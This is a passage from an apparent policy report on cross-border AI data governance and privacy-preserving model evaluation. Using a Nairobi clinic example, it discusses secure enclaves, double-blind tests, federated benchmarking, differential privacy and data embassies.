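The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data has urged the group to set separate cross-border rules for data that trains a model and data that users type into one. The clinic's example supports this distinction. A provider that does not train on a nurse's query can delete it after answering, so a rule on retention and deletion would protect the patient fairly well. Deleting the clinic's old notes offers much less protection once a model has learned from them, so the terms for training data have to be stricter at the start.

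The partnership also warns that developers may move training to countries with weak privacy laws. It recommends that suppliers agree on benefit sharing before or when their data enters a training pipeline, and that people and states be able to pursue claims in other jurisdictions. The last proposal would address the problem of recalling data from abroad, which came up in Kenya's health-data case. It is the least likely to be adopted by consensus, because it would expose companies in powerful countries to foreign claims.

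### Is a seat for everyone worth the wait?

*The Future of Data Governance for Development* (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the working group, observes that trade agreements with data rules cover only some UN members. It argues that international rules are perhaps the only way to reach coherent and enforceable global standards. The UN tracks might help with coherence, but nothing in them is enforceable. In the Compact, governments promised only to build on the working group's results as they pursue "common understandings".

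The Panel's record shows that a body with members from every region can work quickly. It produced a report in four months and a brief on a complicated incident in about two months, because no government had to approve either. The working group has taken more than a year and a half, largely because its members must agree. But working without government approval also makes the Panel easier to ignore. The United States voted against its appointment and has approved nothing in its reports.

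Waiting for consensus makes sense where states would use a common text, such as a shared format for AI incident reports. The format could specify which details of a harmful answer a hospital should record and which it should leave out so that nobody recognises the patient. Kenya could then send the same report to Brazil, the European Union and the developer. A voluntary format would be enough, and it would become more useful with every country that adopted it. The working group's list does not include such a format, although safe data flows are part of its mandate.

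The procedure is much too slow for urgent warnings about a dangerous model. A state would do better to contact the developer and any friendly safety institute directly, and leave the UN to study the case afterwards.

### China's rival offers

China has appealed to developing states inside and outside the UN. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, and spoke of sharing Chinese experience and products with the global South. In October 2026 China followed with its "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for UN-centred AI rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026).

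Open models could let the Nairobi clinic keep its notes in Kenya, a benefit that neither a seat in the Dialogue nor a principle from the working group would provide. The clinic would still depend on the developer, whether Chinese or American, for new versions.

An organisation with its own budget could provide training and computing power without waiting for 193 states to agree. But the host would probably have much influence over it, especially if the host paid most of the costs. Before contributing data to a joint project, a member would want to know who could train on the data, where the copies would be and whether it could take them back.

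China also announced a Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative in November 2024. It encourages data transfers for ordinary business but accepts that states may restrict them for security or the public interest. This suits governments that want foreign investment without giving up their data storage laws. The initiative requires very little of China, which Bovarini and colleagues rank among the strictest countries on sending data abroad. A Kenyan company could not rely on it to get data out of China. A research report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, attributes the poor flow of data in the Asia-Pacific region to the lack of common rules, weak trust and differing ideas of privacy.

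Votes at the UN give some indication of how developing states respond. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, by consensus and with more than 140 co-sponsors. States gave up nothing by supporting it, and the United States supported it too. Russia introduced the draft voted on in November 2026, although Mills presents that vote as part of a push led by China. Fewer than half of the delegations that took part voted for the draft. Zambia, which co-chairs a UN group on AI capacity-building with China, abstained.

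## Testing AI systems without exporting the data

A foreign tester can find out how a model performs on a clinic's notes without holding a copy of the notes. If the model is open-weight, the clinic can run the test itself. But many companies keep their best models secret, so either the clinic sends the company its test questions and risks exposing them, or the company gives the clinic its model. Companies rarely hand over their models, because the most advanced commercial ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out.

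Test questions often leak into the data used to train AI models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. Contracts can forbid a company to keep the questions, but they don't prevent accidental leaks. Secure enclaves, federated evaluation and differential privacy are technical ways to reduce the risk, and data embassies are a legal one.

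### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that shields a computation from the operator of the machine. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. A cloud engineer who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

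Suppose Kenya's health ministry has turned the Nairobi clinic's two hundred notes into a secret test, and an American company has a secret medical model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, they would proceed like this:

1. The two sides agree on the test. Each can give the other a mock version of its secret, such as invented notes in the same format, to help with writing the code.
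2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside.
3. Both sides ask the chip for a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on. If the two differ, they stop.
4. The ministry sends its encrypted notes and the company its encrypted model, each with the code it needs. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
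5. Each side reviews the other's code. The company can black out trade secrets, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave puts the notes to the model, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

| | Health ministry | Company | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and correct diagnoses | Yes | No | Encrypted only |
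| Model weights | No | Yes | Encrypted only |
| Model's answers and score | If both sides agree | If both sides agree | Encrypted only |

If the enclave is in Virginia, an encrypted copy of the notes leaves Kenya, and a chip in Virginia decrypts it during the test. A regulator could reasonably treat this as a transfer of personal data, so the ministry might still need a legal basis for it. If the enclave were in Nairobi, the notes would stay in Kenya and the encrypted model would travel instead, but somebody would have to install the right chips in Nairobi.

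Both sides still have to trust the chip makers, who vouch for each chip's signature and write its lowest layer of software, which outsiders cannot inspect. Both sides also have to trust that the cloud operator and the chip maker will not conspire against them, and that the rest of the software has no serious flaws.

Such flaws do occur. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in WhatsApp's enclave service, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint, so a malicious employee of Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load harmful code without changing the fingerprint. The auditors found this flaw before it caused any known harm, but a health ministry without security engineers would probably have missed it.

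The ministry also needs to know that the company submitted the same model it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the model's fingerprint in a public log alongside its score. A nurse's software could then check that each answer came from the tested model. This would require the company to run its everyday service in enclaves too, which costs more than a single test.

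### What the enclave pilots found

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of the method by the company Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such tests. The three organisations used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of their secrets. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither side controlled the machine. With everyone on one call, preparing and approving the test took about 27 minutes, and moving the files and running the computation took another 71 seconds.

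Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge measured the overhead by running a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The table compares the enclave with two ordinary machines. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| | Enclave | Similar machine without an enclave | Graphics processor |
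|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the graphics processor, mostly because the enclave ran on slow chips. Using the enclave on those chips roughly doubled the price. Accuracy was lower mainly because the researchers had compressed the model to fit into memory, and the enclave itself had little effect on it.

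If each of the ministry's two hundred notes took 1,000 tokens, including the answer, the test would cost about $12 and take 30 hours in this enclave. On the graphics processor, it would cost 24 cents and take 17 minutes. A single small test is affordable even in the enclave. Newer graphics processors can run enclaves themselves, and Nvidia, which makes them, says this slows them by less than 5%.

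Google then allowed two tests of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from a reserve held by MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and no model had ever processed them. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests on 27 August. Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

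These tests relied on Google more than the design is supposed to. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the fingerprints. Its engineers also found it too difficult to rebuild the whole model from public components, so some of the code was not on the approved list and outsiders could not inspect it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The tests therefore protected the prompts well against carelessness, such as an engineer adding them to the training data by mistake, but less well against a dishonest company. A ministry with doubts about Google could insist that the tests run on another firm's cloud, as the 2024 trial did.

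Trask and colleagues do not report scores, prompt counts or costs for the Gemini tests. Their paper shows that two organisations can test a secret model with secret questions, but it does not show how safe the model is. Testing the largest models would require many linked enclaves, which the team has not yet tried. None of the three pilots involved a developing state.

In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is the American member of the International Network, agreed to do research with OpenMined on tests that keep data, models or benchmarks confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces the project but reports no results. OpenMined has also worked with the research group EleutherAI on a way for outsiders to query a private training dataset. With a company's consent, a health ministry might use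 a similar method to check whether its patients' notes were in the training data.

### Federated evaluation

In a federated evaluation across hospitals, the organisers send the model to each hospital. Each one runs the same test on its own records and sends back only the scores, which the organisers combine.

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton et al., 2023) describes a free platform for testing medical AI models without exporting the data. A hospital puts its records into a common format and registers a description of them. It then downloads the model in a package with everything needed to run it. The test needs no internet connection, so staff can check what it produced before they send anything.

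Developers can train models in a similar way, by having each hospital train a copy and return the changes to the copy's weights. But these changes carry far more information about the patients than a few scores do, so the privacy risk is higher.

The platform's main trial tested how well 41 models outlined brain tumours on scans at 32 sites on six continents. Given that spread, some of the sites must have been in developing countries, and staff of hospitals in Mumbai, Bengaluru and Cali co-wrote the later results paper. Developing countries were therefore better represented than in the enclave pilots, although the participants were hospitals and researchers, not governments, and the models analysed scans instead of giving advice. A follow-up study had attracted 51 institutions by August 2024, according to MLCommons.

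Users complained about sparse documentation and uninformative error messages. The platform also provided so little information about each dataset that organisers had to check by hand whether it suited the model.

A more serious difficulty is in the scores. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, found that the tumour models did well on average but failed in the worst cases. Combining scores can hide such failures. If hospital *i* tests the model on $n_i$ patients and gets a score of $s_i$, the usual combined score is

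$$\bar{s}=\frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Suppose a model is right for 92% of 800 patients in Boston, 90% of 150 in São Paulo and 60% of 50 in Nairobi. Its combined score is 90.1%, which looks safe enough, even though the model is wrong for two in five of the patients in Nairobi. Publishing each hospital's score separately would reveal the problem, but the fewer patients a score covers, the more someone can learn from it about each of them.

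The hospitals also receive a copy of the model, which a company may not want to share. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Google Cloud and MLCommons have since made it possible to run MedPerf inside enclaves, so hospitals can test a model without access to its code. That makes the method acceptable to more companies, but it brings back the need to trust a cloud operator and a chip maker.

### Differential privacy

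Published totals can expose a patient even without names, as the weekly clinic reports in the chapter on Kenya showed. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the figures, and it quantifies the protection.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a particular patient. A publishing method $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

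$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

In words, including any one patient can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Larger values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) allow more accurate figures but protect patients less. If ε were zero, the results would be equally likely with or without any one patient, so they would be useless as statistics.

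In the earlier example, the clinic had 87 patients on HIV treatment one week and 88 the next, which revealed the new patient's HIV status. One patient can change this count by at most 1, so the clinic can achieve ε-differential privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. This distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. With ε at 0.5, the noise might be +2 in the first week and −3 in the second. The clinic would then publish 89 and 85, an apparent fall of four, although the true number rose by one.

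A neighbour might know everyone else's status and think the new patient was as likely as not to be on HIV treatment. The exact count would have made him certain, but the second count could make him at most 62% sure.

The same noise affects test scores. The last column shows its effect if the ministry publishes how many of its two hundred notes the model diagnosed correctly:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Range of the noise, 95% of the time | Effect on the score |
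|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | ±30 | ±15 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | ±6 | ±3 points |
| 1 | 2.7 times | ±3 | ±1.5 points |
| 5 | 148 times | ±0.6 | ±0.3 points |

An error of six hardly matters in a county with 20,000 patients, but in a clinic with 88 it could hide the start of an outbreak. The same level of protection therefore reduces accuracy more in small datasets, which are common in poorer countries.

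The values of ε also add up when the same patient appears in several figures. Weekly counts at 0.5 each total 26 after a year, which leaves almost no privacy guarantee. A live dashboard like the one in Uganda's health agreement would reach that total much sooner unless it added far more noise.

Differential privacy also protects individuals rather than groups. If a government considers a border district's disease rate sensitive, differential privacy won't hide it, because the method is designed to keep such rates accurate.

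Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that combines differential privacy with enclaves. A language model summarises how people use Google's AI tools, and the system publishes only noisy counts for each category of use. Outsiders can inspect the code, although Google acknowledges weaknesses in current enclaves. The companies that promised in New Delhi to publish anonymous findings on AI use could adopt this design. They would also need to disclose the privacy parameter ε, because without it outsiders cannot judge how much the noise protects users.

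### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in another country where a state keeps its data under its own law. Its usual purpose is to let the government keep working from a copy abroad if a disaster, such as an invasion or a cyberattack, shuts down the servers at home.

A host state normally has power over every computer on its territory, including the power to search or seize it, and must give up some of that power for a data embassy to work. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and now keeps critical government data and services there. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argues that carefully designed law and technology can let a state exercise digital sovereignty outside its own territory (Legal Theory Blog, *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026).

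In 2021, Monaco followed Estonia in choosing Luxembourg to host its data embassy. Bahrain chose a different legal basis, a 2018 law that invites other states to keep data there under their own rules. Saudi Arabia published a draft of a similar law in April 2025. A host can repeal such a law unilaterally, so a guest state would be wise to get a treaty as well. India has explored opening a data embassy in the United Arab Emirates and could also become a host, since Singapore has considered opening one in Gujarat.

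Only a few states have formal data embassies. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk* (Davison, 2026) reports that Gartner, a consultancy that advises technology buyers, expects at least 15% of countries in volatile regions to have data embassy agreements by 2029. The forecast covers agreements, not working data centres.

The war in the Gulf has increased interest in the idea. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* reports that drones hit Amazon data centres in the region in March 2026, after which airports and a stock market stopped working. The attacks are a good argument for keeping a copy of vital records in another country, but not for keeping it in the Gulf. Immunity from the host's police does not protect a building from a third country's drones. A state worried about war would need copies in several places and would have to guard each one.

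The same article, by a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, calls data embassies a possible form of "sovereignty washing", in which developing countries pay to remain as dependent as before, under a new name. Estonia had help from Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia, and Saudi Arabia's plans rely on Nvidia, Google and Oracle.

How much this matters depends on what the supplier does. A company that only sells a server usually cannot read what is on it, but one that runs the cloud service may be able to. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad, and an agreement between Kenya and Luxembourg would not change that. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the Act, according to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD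 Act Objections* (2026). A state can protect itself better by encrypting the data and keeping the keys, but it then has to process the data on machines it controls or in an enclave.

Estonia built its data embassy to keep the government running, but a developing state could in principle use one to store secret test questions near powerful computers and invite companies to bring their models. Kenya's storage rule for health data would still be an obstacle if the questions contained patients' records, because a server in Luxembourg is outside Kenya whatever law applies to it.

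### Consent, benefits and computing power

A hospital that encrypts patients' notes still needs a lawful ground for using them outside treatment, even if the company never sees a patient's name, just as the São Paulo hospital did when it wanted to send notes to Paris.

These methods do not determine who profits either. Karargyris and colleagues observe that a hospital may bear more of the risk than the developer and receive much less of the benefit. But a hospital that keeps its data and approves each test separately retains its bargaining power, so it can ask each time for a fee, free use of the model or a copy of the results.

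Secrecy makes bad tests harder to catch. In the International Network's second exercise, Canadian staff noticed a faulty copyright question because they could read it. A company that fails a secret test cannot check whether the questions were fair, and neither can the public. The ministry could ask independent doctors to review the questions under a duty of confidentiality. The two sides should also agree before the test on who may publish the score, because they could program the enclave to send a bad result only to the company.

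Poorer countries also have fewer of the computers these methods require. A hospital that cannot run the model cannot join a federated test, so the combined score leaves out patients like its own. Renting an enclave abroad to process two hundred notes is cheap, but it still means depending on the same few cloud and chip companies.

Enclave tests also need skilled reviewers. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. Nobody at the Nairobi clinic could tell whether a company's code might leak the clinic's notes, and Kenya's health ministry may have very few people who could. Several East African ministries could share one team of reviewers, since they would all be checking much the same software.
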